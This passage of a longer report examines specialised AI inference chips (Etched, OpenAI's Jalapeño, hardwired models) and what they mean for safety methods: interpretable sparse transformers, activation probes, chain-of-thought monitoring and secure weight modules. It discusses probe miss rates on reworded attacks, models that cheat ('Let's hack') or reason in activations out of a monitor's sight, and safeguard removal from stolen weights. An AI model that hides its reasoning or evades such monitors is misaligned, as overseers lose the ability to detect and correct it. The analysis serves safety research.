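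Liu and colleagues estimate what an owner pays each time a hardwired model changes, while Kamal and Pedram estimate the extra circuitry a designer must add once so that the weights can change freely. The largest image generator has less than a million bits of weights, while gpt-oss has about 480 billion. Memory also takes an unusually large amount of circuitry in superconducting logic, so the factors of 6.8 and 11 cannot be applied to the HC1 or the gpt-oss design.

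Liu and colleagues offer a partial comparison for ordinary silicon. They laid out circuits for a single matrix of about 131,000 weights. The hardwired version, including its arithmetic, took up 95% of the area that SRAM would need just to store the same weights. A replaceable version would need arithmetic circuits as well as the SRAM, and a great many of them to match the hardwired version's speed. Hardwiring the matrix directly, with a separate multiplier for every weight, took up 14.3 times the area of the SRAM. The saving in the smaller design therefore comes from the way the wires group the inputs, not from hardwiring alone.

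## Etched's transformer chip and OpenAI's Jalapeño: do specialised chips slow new architectures?

An architecture-specific chip can take new weights without new masks, but supporting a new architecture is harder. If a chip's circuits suit only transformers, a promising model with another architecture has to run on different hardware or wait for a new chip. Some researchers worry that such architectures will never be tested fairly. Etched once used much the same prediction as a selling point, because it expected its chips to keep transformers ahead of other architectures.

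### Etched's original bet

Three Harvard dropouts started Etched in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. When Etched announced its Sohu chip in 2024, it argued that leading models had stopped changing in ways that mattered to chip designers. By its account, GPT-2 and Llama 3, released five years apart, differed mainly in scale. Spending had also grown enough to pay for custom hardware. Etched put the cost of a chip project at $50 million to $100 million, and a 1% saving on a model that costs $10 billion to run is worth $100 million.

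Etched's technical case rested on the small share of a GPU's transistors that do the main calculations in a transformer. An H100 has about 270,000 circuits that multiply two numbers and add the result to a total. At 10,000 transistors each, they use 2.7 billion of the chip's 80 billion transistors, or about 3%. Etched concluded that most of a GPU's area goes to making it programmable, and that a transformer chip could use that area for more arithmetic circuits instead. This overstates the possible saving, because the rest of a GPU also includes on-chip memory and the connections to external memory and other chips, which a transformer chip needs too.

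Etched said eight Sohu chips would process 500,000 tokens per second running Llama 70B, as many as it expected from 160 H100s. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, so the eight chips would have to perform 70 quadrillion operations per second. Etched expected to use over 90% of Sohu's arithmetic capacity, compared with about 30% on a GPU, which accounts for a threefold gain. The rest would have to come from Sohu having about five times the arithmetic capacity of the same number of H100s at 8-bit precision. The 500,000 tokens must include users' prompts, since the H100 figures would otherwise exceed what those chips can compute. With 2,048 input tokens for every 128 output tokens, only about 29,000 of the 500,000 would be output.

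These were projections for a chip that nobody outside the company had tested. Chief executive Gavin Uberti described Sohu as "by design only able to run transformers" in Masters of Scale's *Etched is ready to disrupt the AI chip market*, an interview recorded before DeepSeek made headlines in January 2025.

### The chip Etched delivered

The product that Etched (2026) announced on 30 June 2026 is less restricted. Etched reported that its systems were running Mamba as well as the transformers DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama. Mamba belongs to a family called state-space models, which handle earlier text differently. A transformer compares each new token with all the earlier ones, which is why its key-value cache keeps growing. A Mamba layer keeps a summary of fixed size, h, and updates it with each new token x:

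new h = A × old h + B × x

The layer then computes its output from h. A and B depend partly on the token, so the model can learn what to keep and what to discard. The summary uses the same amount of memory after 100,000 tokens as after ten. A chip with circuits only for the transformer's comparisons could not do this update efficiently.

Two of Etched's investors acknowledge that its plan changed. Hamid (2026), in *Etched*, an essay from the venture firm Kleiner Perkins, writes that the original thesis "expanded to inference more broadly" as the market developed. Raghuram and Wang (2026), in *How to Win the Largest Market in AI*, an essay for Andreessen Horowitz, write that Etched has not built "a transformer-only machine". Some press accounts exaggerate the change. TNW's *Etched raises $700M at a $21B valuation led by Jane Street* describes Etched's founding idea as etching a single model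 into silicon, which is closer to Taalas's approach, but Etched's launch text promised a chip for every transformer.

The sources of the speed have changed as well. Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) credits arithmetic circuits that run at less than half the voltage of those in most AI chips, and a fast network that lets all the chips in a cluster share one pool of memory. Hamid explains that the power a circuit uses when it switches rises roughly with the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage cuts that power to about a quarter. The same electricity could then supply up to four times as many circuits, though transistors switch more slowly at low voltage, which would offset some of the gain.

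Neither technique depends on the transformer. Etched seems to have found that it could get much of its advantage without excluding other architectures, though it has not published the circuit design or explained the decision. Etched did not use the name Sohu in any of its June or August 2026 announcements. The clearest example of an architecture-specific chip therefore never reached customers in the form Etched first described.

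Investors have backed Etched's broader plan, raising its valuation from $5 billion in December 2025 to $10.3 billion in July 2026 and $21 billion in August, when it raised another $700 million. Etched (2026) reports more than $1 billion in customer contracts and names one customer, the trading firm Jane Street, which received its first rack in July and says it is pleased with early results. Jane Street also led the August funding round and was already an investor, according to TNW. eWeek's *Etched's AI Chip Contracts Top $1B Ahead of First Shipments* (2026) noted in July that Etched had released no third-party benchmarks, so the performance figures still come from the company itself.

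### Jalapeño

OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño on 24 June 2026, six days before Etched's announcement. OpenAI had also decided against tying its chip closely to one kind of model, even though it controls the models the chip will run.

Its engineers explained why at Hot Chips, an industry conference. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports their argument that a single request makes different demands on hardware at different stages. Prefill mostly needs arithmetic, while decode mostly needs memory bandwidth. Some systems also add a small "draft" model that guesses several tokens ahead for the main model to check. If an operator bought a different chip for each stage, some chips would sit idle as the mix of work changed, and idle chips still draw power. Jalapeño handles every stage and switches off the parts that a stage does not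 need.

Jalapeño looks a lot like a high-end GPU from the outside. It has 216 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which delivers 15,400 GB per second, almost five times the H100's rate. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), written by SemiAnalysis analysts who visited the lab, calls it a "generalized inference chip" and rejects the common view that OpenAI tailored it to its own models. OpenAI showed the analysts the chip running the video game Doom.

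Running Doom on Jalapeño shows that programmers can make the chip do almost anything, but not that it does everything efficiently. OpenAI's published tests covered gpt-oss 120B, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5, which are all mixture-of-experts transformers. OpenAI has published no comparable result for Mamba or any other non-transformer. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* infers from OpenAI's patents that the chip uses a systolic array, a grid of arithmetic units that holds weights in place while other numbers flow past. Google's TPU has the same general structure and is weak on architectures that make little use of large matrices, so Jalapeño probably is too.

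OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs on the three models. Shan and colleagues watched some of the runs in person, but OpenAI supplied all the numbers. They also think Blackwell is the wrong chip to compare against, because NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, uses the same new type of memory as Jalapeño and was already starting to ship in August, when OpenAI had only engineering samples. Using NVIDIA's own figures, they estimate that Rubin's performance per megawatt is 5.4 times that of one Blackwell system. That estimate relies on different tests from OpenAI's, so the two ratios are not directly comparable. Still, one new generation of flexible chips may have improved efficiency by more than OpenAI gained over Blackwell through specialisation.

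OpenAI says Jalapeño took nine months from initial design to tape-out, with help from its own models. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* gives 18 to 24 months as the usual time to design an ASIC from scratch, and suggests that Broadcom also saved time by reusing circuits from earlier chips. The nine months began when engineers first wrote code describing the circuits, while Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hires. The timeline OpenAI presented at Hot Chips dates the concept to late 2024, and the company planned to put the first chips into service by the end of 2026. Even at this unusually fast pace, an architecture that needed new silicon would therefore wait about two years, unless later projects go faster. Etched took three years to deliver its first rack.

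### How much computing runs on custom chips

Custom chips now provide a large share of the world's AI computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that NVIDIA's chips provided just over 60% of the total, with Google's and Amazon's own designs making up much of the rest. AMD's GPUs account for some of the remainder, so custom ASICs provided less than 40%. This is compatible with the estimate that GPUs bring in about 80% of AI chip revenue, because Google and Amazon mostly use their chips in their own data centres and don't pay NVIDIA's profit margin on them.

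Most of that custom computing runs on Google's TPUs and Amazon's equivalent, which accept a wide range of models and can train them as well. Chips at the specialised end of the scale have hardly any share yet. But more companies are designing their own. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that Microsoft has its own designs and that Anthropic confirmed in August that it wants to build a chip-design team. (Every additional design is also another kind of chip for an outside verifier to understand.)

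Growing demand explains much of this. Raghuram and Wang report that Google was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month by May 2026, about 300 times as many as two years earlier. They argue that a computing task moves to dedicated hardware once it becomes large and stable, as graphics and network traffic did. Inference is certainly large, but it is less clear that it is stable, and Etched's own backers disagree about whether it is. Sequoia's *Partnering with Etched* says that models change every few weeks and that developers keep reinventing attention, the mechanism by which a transformer compares tokens.

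GPU makers are buying specialised technology too. In December 2025 Groq, whose chips keep a model's weights in fast on-chip memory, announced that it had given NVIDIA a non-exclusive licence to its inference technology. Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and other senior staff moved to NVIDIA, while Groq continued as a separate company. Press reports valued the deal at about $20 billion. Uberti had told Masters of Scale that NVIDIA would "eventually" make specialised chips, but that long development times would protect Etched's lead. The licence let NVIDIA avoid part of that development time. Like AMD's later purchase of Taalas, the deal could put specialised inference hardware in the same data centres as flexible GPUs. That is better for new architectures than a market in which one replaces the other.

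### The hardware lottery

The worry about lock-in is usually called the "hardware lottery", after the computer scientist Sara Hooker's 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*. An idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Good ideas may fail because they work poorly on the machines of their time.

Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers had worked out most of the essential ideas by the end of the 1980s, including backpropagation, the method for calculating how each weight should change during training. But neural networks need huge numbers of simple operations in parallel, and the computers of the time were built to carry out instructions largely one after another. The field moved towards other methods. GPUs, developed for video games, turned out to suit neural networks well, and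 researchers began using them in earnest in the 2000s. She illustrates the difference with a 2012 experiment in which Google used 16,000 conventional processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same job with two such cores and four GPUs.

On this account, unsuitable hardware held back a good idea for decades. Uberti applies similar reasoning to the transformer, comparing it to x86, the instruction set that most Intel processors use. The popularity of x86 attracted software, which made it more popular still. He argues that researchers can try alternatives when a model costs $100,000 to train, but that few will take the risk at $100 million or $1 billion. Etched went further in its launch text, calling the arrival of chips like Sohu "the point of no return" and saying that any rival architecture would have to run faster on GPUs than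 transformers ran on Sohu.

The strength of this effect depends on how much cheaper the specialised chip is. Suppose it runs transformers at 1/k of a GPU's cost, and a new architecture can run only on GPUs. To match the transformer's serving cost, the new architecture has to do the same job with 1/k of the computation. If Sohu had delivered the twentyfold advantage that Etched promised, a competitor would have had to use only 5% as much computation as a transformer. With an advantage like the 1.5 to 1.9 times that OpenAI reports over Blackwell, it would have to use 53% to 67% as much, which is difficult but realistic for a good new idea. This is a worst case for Jalapeño because programmers could probably adapt the new architecture to run on it.

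### How well software moves between chips

Hooker's essay argued from history. She and four co-authors later tried to measure the problem in *The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023). They studied PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, three frameworks, or software libraries, that researchers use to write models. From each they picked several dozen functions, including the most widely used and a sample of the others. They ran these on GPUs and on Google's TPUs, and recorded which failed and how long the rest took.

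More than 40% of the tested functions in PyTorch, the most popular framework in research, failed in whole or in part on the TPU. About four-fifths of the functions that the group could time on both kinds of chip ran more than ten times slower on the TPU. JAX, which Google developed, had almost no failures on either chip.

PyTorch and JAX ran on the same TPUs, so the chip alone cannot explain PyTorch's failures. Much of the trouble came from software that nobody had yet written or tuned. This makes little difference to a researcher with an unusual idea and a deadline, because the experiment doesn't run either way, but software is much easier to fix than a chip. The test also covered individual functions rather than complete models, so a tenfold slowdown in a rarely used function might hardly affect a model's total running time.

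AI has since made the missing software easier to write. Every chip needs kernels, small programs that carry out one operation efficiently on that chip. OpenAI acknowledges that Jalapeño still needs new kernels for each new family of models. Its engineers used Codex, its coding agent, to get the three models in its tests running at high performance within two months, although none of them had been in the original production plan. For some parts of gpt-oss, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than those written by human experts. These are OpenAI's own results, on transformers that it chose. The same method should still help with unfamiliar architectures, as long as the chip can perform their operations reasonably well.

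New models still run on established chips first. SemiAnalysis says that larger and more recent models are harder to get working on a new chip. By August, NVIDIA and AMD had published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, while OpenAI was reporting results for the predecessors of those models. So the delay seems to be months at most for a model of a familiar type.

### Slower research or slower deployment

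Because of specialised inference chips, researchers might never develop a new architecture, or might develop it and then find it too expensive to offer to users.

Specialised chips are less likely to slow research on new architectures than their deployment, because research mostly happens on flexible hardware. Jalapeño is not designed for training, and OpenAI told Axios that it will continue to rely on NVIDIA, AMD and others. NVIDIA's Rubin handles both training and inference, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference* (2026). A team can therefore still train a small model with a new architecture on GPUs and compare it with a transformer, even if the company serves its customers on specialised chips.

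Training and inference are becoming less separate, however. Developers train reasoning models partly by having them produce many answers, which is inference, and reinforcing the ones that pass a check. If a developer moves this work to inference chips to save money, an architecture that runs badly on them will be slower to train as well. GPUs also favour transformers to some extent. Etched pointed out in 2024 that NVIDIA had already added special support for transformers to its chips.

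New designs have spread despite this. Mixture-of-experts models became standard among the largest models within a few years. Hybrids, which combine some attention layers with layers that keep a fixed-size summary, have moved from experiments to regular releases. AI21 released Jamba in 2024, and Alibaba released Qwen3-Next, in which three out of every four layers keep a fixed-size summary, in 2025. If Llama 3 8B had the same proportion, its key-value cache for 128,000 tokens would shrink from 17 GB to a little over 4 GB.

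Both kinds of model spread partly because they are cheaper to run. Developers even redesign finished models for this reason. *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues, 2026) describes how an NVIDIA team used an automated search to find a more efficient architecture for the already trained gpt-oss 120B, because long reasoning makes the model expensive to serve. Current hardware therefore seems to steer architectural research more than it stops it. Developers quickly adopt designs that save memory traffic or arithmetic on existing chips. They need another reason to adopt a design that costs more to serve, and this could be a problem for architectures whose main benefit is safety.

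Specialised chips are likely to delay new architectures mainly at deployment. On a programmable chip such as Jalapeño, a new architecture needs new kernels, which may take weeks or months to write. On a chip like the original Sohu, it would need new silicon, which would take two or three years, though an operator with enough GPUs could serve it on those in the meantime. Old chips also remain competitive for a while after a better design appears, because their owner has already paid for them and will keep them running as long as the revenue covers electricity and upkeep.

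Money is less of an obstacle than time. If inference on a successful model costs $10 billion, $100 million for a chip suited to its successor is a small expense. Etched made this point in its launch text and promised to build an ASIC for any architecture that overtook the transformer, which is hard to reconcile with its talk of a point of no return. A small laboratory with a good idea but no chip budget would face a higher barrier, because it would first have to persuade a large company that its design was worth building a chip for.

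### Telling lock-in from merit

The transformer's long dominance could reflect either merit or hardware lock-in, since either would keep it on top. Some evidence from state-space models points to merit. GPUs can run a pure Mamba model, so hardware doesn't force designers to include attention, yet those who build hybrids keep some attention layers. Models without attention tend to do worse at exact copying and lookup, and this weakness would remain on any chip because a fixed-size summary cannot hold every detail of an arbitrarily long text.

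Other evidence points to hardware. In 2024, Tri Dao and Albert Gu, who created Mamba, published a second version. They restricted the form of A in the update rule so that most of the work became matrix multiplication, which GPUs do especially fast. This made the core layer two to eight times faster. Mamba-2 may well be the better design, since the speed allowed a much larger summary. But Dao and Gu changed the mathematics to fit the available hardware, much as Hooker's argument would predict.

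A more decisive test would separate an architecture's quality from how fast it runs on existing chips. Researchers could train a transformer and a rival on the same data with the same number of arithmetic operations, put equal effort into tuning both, and compare the results before considering cost. If the rival did as well or better but cost more to run on existing chips, hardware would be the likely reason it failed. If it did worse, the transformer's position would be justified. Tuning both equally would be hard, because engineers have spent nearly a decade improving the transformer.

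A laboratory might shelve an architecture that did well in training if its inference chips could not run it economically. Several such cases would be strong evidence of lock-in, but companies rarely publish their abandoned projects. It would be easier to watch what happens as chips become less restrictive. Etched says its systems already run Mamba. If its customers start to use more non-transformer models than similar companies with less suitable hardware, then hardware was probably part of the reason those models had not spread. If they continue to run transformers almost exclusively, chip-level lock-in becomes a less convincing explanation.

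## Safety methods and what they need from a chip

The weight-sparse transformer is the clearest example so far of an architecture whose main benefit is safety. OpenAI researchers designed it so that people could trace how it reaches an answer. Other safety methods keep the usual architecture but depend on signals inside the model or on the reasoning it writes before answering. Chips differ in how many of these methods they allow.

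### A transformer that people can read

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero. Each neuron takes part in many unrelated calculations, so it is hard to say what any one of them does. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models in which most weights are exactly zero. After each training step they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron with so few connections has little room to mix several concepts. (Mixture-of-experts models are a different case, because almost all their weights are nonzero.)

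The group trained its models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, the researchers removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance at a fixed level. The remaining part, which they call a circuit, had about a sixteenth as many connections as the equivalent circuit in a dense model of similar overall ability. The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

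Reading a circuit also helped the group predict a mistake. One model determines how to close a nested list by averaging a "bracket" signal over all the text so far, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model treat a nested list as a flat one. Very long lists did cause this mistake, both in that model and in dense models of similar ability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach to single weights and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models.

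Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in both training and inference, as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues attribute some of this to their training method, which leaves many neurons permanently inactive. Much of the rest arises because GPUs process sparse weights inefficiently. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second in its matrix units, but only about 60 trillion in its other circuits. The matrix units work on whole blocks of up to 128 by 256 numbers. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a block of that size contains about 33 useful weights and more than 32,000 zeros, and the GPU multiplies them all. When fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero, Gao and colleagues found it more efficient to use the slower circuits.

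The weight-sparse transformer is poorly suited to available chips, and Gao and colleagues doubt that any chip could change this completely. To skip the zero weights, a chip has to carry each remaining weight from memory to the arithmetic circuit that uses it. The wiring for these arbitrary routes takes up area that a chip for dense models can use for arithmetic.

### Whether hardwiring would make sparse models cheaper

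That objection depends on the chip loading weights from memory, which a hardwired chip does not do. Nobody appears to have designed a hardwired chip for weight-sparse models, so any estimate of the saving is inferred from other designs.

In the gpt-oss design by Liu and colleagues, each weight is a wire from an input to the region for that weight's value, so a zero weight would need no wire. If one weight in 1,000 were nonzero, a neuron with 2,880 inputs would have about three wires. But each neuron has 106 counting blocks, and three wires would use at most three of them, leaving the rest as wasted silicon. To benefit from the zero weights, a manufacturer would have to design a new base with far fewer blocks per neuron, which is a large commitment to a type of model that nobody yet uses commercially.

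The saving could be large on a base designed for sparsity. In the most optimistic case, only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, and the whole penalty of 100 to 1,000 times comes from multiplying zeros. A chip that skipped the zeros would then do from a tenth as many multiplications to about as many as a comparable dense model. A real chip would do worse, because the inputs would still have to reach scattered places, so part of the wiring problem would remain. Sparse models also tend to be much wider than dense ones of the same ability, which would enlarge the key-value cache, and the HC1 already has little SRAM to spare.

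Hardwiring would not make training cheaper, and the cost of training is the larger obstacle. Gao and colleagues have not scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. A model that small is cheap to run on almost any hardware.

They see more promise in using sparse models to explain dense ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations, the lists of numbers that layers pass on. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark after a double one. Altering a model's activations while it runs is called steering. Steering takes a little extra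 software on a GPU, but a chip with fixed circuits has to include a way to write to the activations.

### How activation probes work

An activation probe only needs to read activations. It is a small classifier that detects something such as a harmful request from the numbers inside the model. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, define in a form equivalent to this:

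score = b + (w · x₁ + w · x₂ + … + w · xₙ) ÷ n

Here x₁ to xₙ are the activations for the prompt's n tokens, taken from one layer in the middle of the model. The list w is as long as each activation, and w · x is the sum of the two lists' entry-by-entry products. Engineers find w and the constant b by training on prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless, without changing the model's own weights. A standard function converts the score to a value between 0 and 1, and the system flags the prompt if that value is above a chosen threshold.

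Suppose each activation has three numbers, w is (2, −1, 1) and b is −1. Two tokens have activations (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 2). Their dot products with w are 3 and 1, which average 2. Adding b gives a score of 1, which the sigmoid function converts to 0.73, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag the prompt.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and the researchers compared them with a conventional filter, a separate language model that classifies the prompt.

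| Error | Simple linear probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks, very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks, reworded to avoid detection | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe fails on long prompts because it averages over every token, and a short harmful request barely changes an average over several hundred thousand. The improved probe averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest result. It costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language-model filter. The best arrangement used the probe for clear cases and sent the rest, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the error bars are wide. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini, partly because of this work. The error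 rates come from test sets, not live use, and the last row suggests that a determined attacker would often get through.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic ran in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month. A linear probe screened the conversations and sent about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. The final decision combined both scores, which works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. The system flagged 0.05% of requests. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 1,700 hours of trying to break it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at roughly 1%.

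### Getting the signals out of the chip

Probes need little extra computation because the model has to compute its activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe reading all the layers of a 27-billion-weight model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate filter with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion. Copying the activations adds little delay on a GPU, where software can read them as each layer finishes. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) found no measurable delay from capturing one layer when the model handled a single request, and a 0.067% delay when it handled eight. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) found that a complete probe slowed token production by less than 0.5%.

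Activations are normally "used, then discarded", as Anthropic puts it. A designer trying to save circuitry could easily omit any way for outside software to access them. Bajic does not mention such access among the HC1's adjustable features, so it is unclear whether the chip allows it.

Bandwidth should not be the obstacle to exporting activations. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each passes on 4,096 numbers per token. At 16 bits per number and 17,000 tokens per second, exporting all of them would take about 4.5 GB per second, which a modern server slot can carry. Exporting a single layer would take 1/32 of that bandwidth, but Cunningham and colleagues found that probes miss more attacks when they read fewer layers.

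The chip could also run the probe itself and send out only the score. A linear probe for all 32 layers would have about 131,000 weights, as many as a rank-16 adapter for one of the model's large matrices, so it would fit in SRAM. The circuits that multiply a layer's input by an adapter's matrix A already do the same kind of arithmetic, so a designer would mainly have to add a path for the score to leave the chip. A built-in probe could also work like the monitors in *GateWatch* (2026), which are lookup tables that combine yes-or-no signals from the model. They process each layer's activations as the layer runs, without storing them. GateWatch is software, but small lookup tables are easy to build in hardware.

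A probe built into the chip should be programmable rather than hardwired along with the model. The simple probe's failure on long prompts shows that developers may need to change how a probe combines tokens as well as its weights. Attackers will also look for wording that a fixed probe misses.

If the chip exposes none of the model's internals, the owner can run a second copy of the model on a GPU, feed it the same text and read the activations there. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) points out that this requires another full pass through the model, which cancels most of the compute that a probe saves. The copy can at least read finished text in parallel, but an H100 can process at most about 60,000 tokens per second with a model of this size, so one GPU could check the output of no more than three HC1 cards. Rounding differences between the copies may be a smaller problem. *Same Probe,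 Different Numbers* (2026) found that, for a fixed input, a probe trained at one numerical precision works at another, although the HC1's 3-bit weights are an unusually severe test.

Outside filters still run on ordinary hardware, so they cost as much as before even if hardwiring makes the model itself twenty times cheaper. A filter that used to add a few per cent to the cost of running the model could then cost as much as the model. Probes, which read the model's activations, would therefore save the most on hardwired chips, where access to those activations is least certain.

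### Reasoning in text

Monitoring a model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought, requires much less from the hardware because the chip only has to output the text. A second model can then read the text and flag signs of bad intent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, explains why the transformer makes this monitoring possible.

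Within a transformer, information moves from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. It can return to a lower layer only through the text, when the token chosen at the top enters at the bottom as part of the next input. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can perform in one pass therefore has to go through written tokens. People can usually understand those tokens because the model learned to write from human text. In tests, models that were about to cheat have written phrases such as "Let's hack".

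Korbak and colleagues caution that monitoring a model's written reasoning can miss misbehavior. A model may write harmless-looking steps while doing the incriminating reasoning in its activations, and some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. Training can also make the written reasoning harder to read or less accurate as a record of the model's actual reasoning.

A different architecture could remove the check. Researchers have built models that reason by feeding activations back into earlier layers, without choosing a word at each step. A monitor would then have only numbers to examine. Korbak and colleagues warn that such models "might not need to verbalize any of their thoughts", and they ask developers to weigh this loss before adopting a new design.

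Hardware lock-in could help preserve chain-of-thought monitoring. If a company's chips ran token-by-token transformers cheaply and other designs badly, the company would have a financial reason to keep its models' reasoning in text. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that the most advanced AIs "have to keep looking like LLMs" if developers want to base their safety arguments on such monitoring. None of these works discusses chips, so the link to hardware is an inference.

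The protection may already be weakening, because text-free reasoning does not require a new kind of model. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers believe OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. According to a press report cited in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which sends each token through the same layers several times before it produces the next one. Each extra pass allows more reasoning steps that are not written out.

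A looped model uses ordinary transformer operations, so a transformer chip could probably run one. Hardwired chips might give manufacturers a reason to prefer looped models, because a chip's cost depends largely on how many weights it holds, and an extra pass through the same layers adds computation without adding weights. If manufacturers followed that incentive, they would hardwire models that are harder to monitor.

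Ordinary progress in training has a similar effect. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), from a team at OpenAI, reports that models reason better without writing as they get better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes add to this. The team expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, concludes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that monitoring relies on are weakening. Chips that fix the architecture would slow only the architectural changes, while chips that fix the weights would stop all of these causes, but only for the model they contain.

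### A research subject that stays the same

Fixed weights also help safety research because results about a hardwired model stay valid for as long as its chips are in use. Gao and colleagues needed about a day of one researcher's time for each circuit they examined by hand, and those circuits performed trivial tasks in tiny models. A careful study of a commercially useful model could take months, and if the model isn't hardwired, its developer may have replaced it by then. Probes benefit too, because engineers train them for a particular model, task and precision, as *Same Probe, Different Numbers* notes.

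Researchers can keep an unchanged copy of any openly available model, but its users may move to another version. A hardwired chip will keep running the version the researchers studied, provided they tested the rounded weights in the chip and its owner has not added an adapter. Attackers also benefit from the fixed weights, because a prompt that defeats the model's own safety training will keep working until a filter or an adapter blocks it.

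### Which safety changes each chip allows

The table compares how an owner would make each change. The entries for specialised chips are partly inferred from the designs described so far, and the middle column assumes a chip restricted to transformers, like the original Sohu.

| Safety change | GPU | Architecture-specific chip | Model-specific chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Edit the text | Edit the text | Edit the text |
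| Outside filter | Update software | Update software | Update software on the server or another chip |
| Adapter | Load a small file | Load a small file, if the chip supports adapters | Possible on the HC1, but not in the gpt-oss design |
| Activation probe | Add software | Possible if the chip exposes activations | Needs exposed activations or a built-in probe |
| Steering | Add software | Possible if software can write to activations | Needs a built-in way to write to activations |
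| Retrained weights | Load a new file | Load a new file | New masks and chips, at an estimated $44.3 million for gpt-oss 120B |
| New architecture | Write new software | New chip, unless the existing circuits can run it | New base design, masks and chips |

A weight-sparse transformer is still a transformer, so it counts as retrained weights on the first two kinds of chip, but it would probably waste as much arithmetic on a transformer chip as it does on a GPU. On a chip that does not support direct steering, an adapter might produce some of the same effects. However, an adapter's correction depends on the layer's input, so it cannot add the same fixed change to every token, as steering often does.

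## Who controls a model once it is in a chip

A developer who wants to make a safety change to a model may not own the chip that runs it. A company that serves a model from its own data centre can install the change itself, but one that sells hardware containing the model has to rely on its customers to install it. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes several ways of tying weights to hardware. A developer can encrypt the weights so that only a verified, isolated part of an authorised processor can read them, or make them work correctly only on a chip with a particular physical fingerprint. Hardwiring the weights into the chip, as Taalas does, ties them to the hardware most tightly.

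Encryption can keep a model under the developer's control on a machine that someone else owns. A developer who sells a hardwired chip gives up most of that control, because the buyer gets a working model that the developer cannot take back.

### The secure weight module

A secure weight module would be a tamper-resistant device that holds a model's weights, does all the computation itself and never releases them. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) set out what such a device would need. Most of them work at Irregular, an AI security company, or the research institute RAND.

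The developer would use attestation to check that the module was genuine, then load the encrypted weights. After that, the module would accept prompts and return answers, but it would have no command for reading or copying the weights. The chip inside would have no operating system and could perform only the operations that a transformer needs. Its memory would have two parts, a write-once store for the weights and a working area for everything else, with fixed connections designed to stop weight data leaking out. A separate circuit would check for invalid operations. If someone broke into the case, the module would erase its contents.

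The main threat is theft by a government or a similarly capable group. Today's secure processors depend on dozens of components, and an attacker who compromises any one of them may get access to the weights. The thief would then have a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and could remove its safeguards. Gekker and colleagues cite research in which relatively few training examples were enough to remove safeguards without reducing the model's abilities. An attacker who can only send prompts to a module might still get a harmful answer from the model, but could not make an unrestricted copy.

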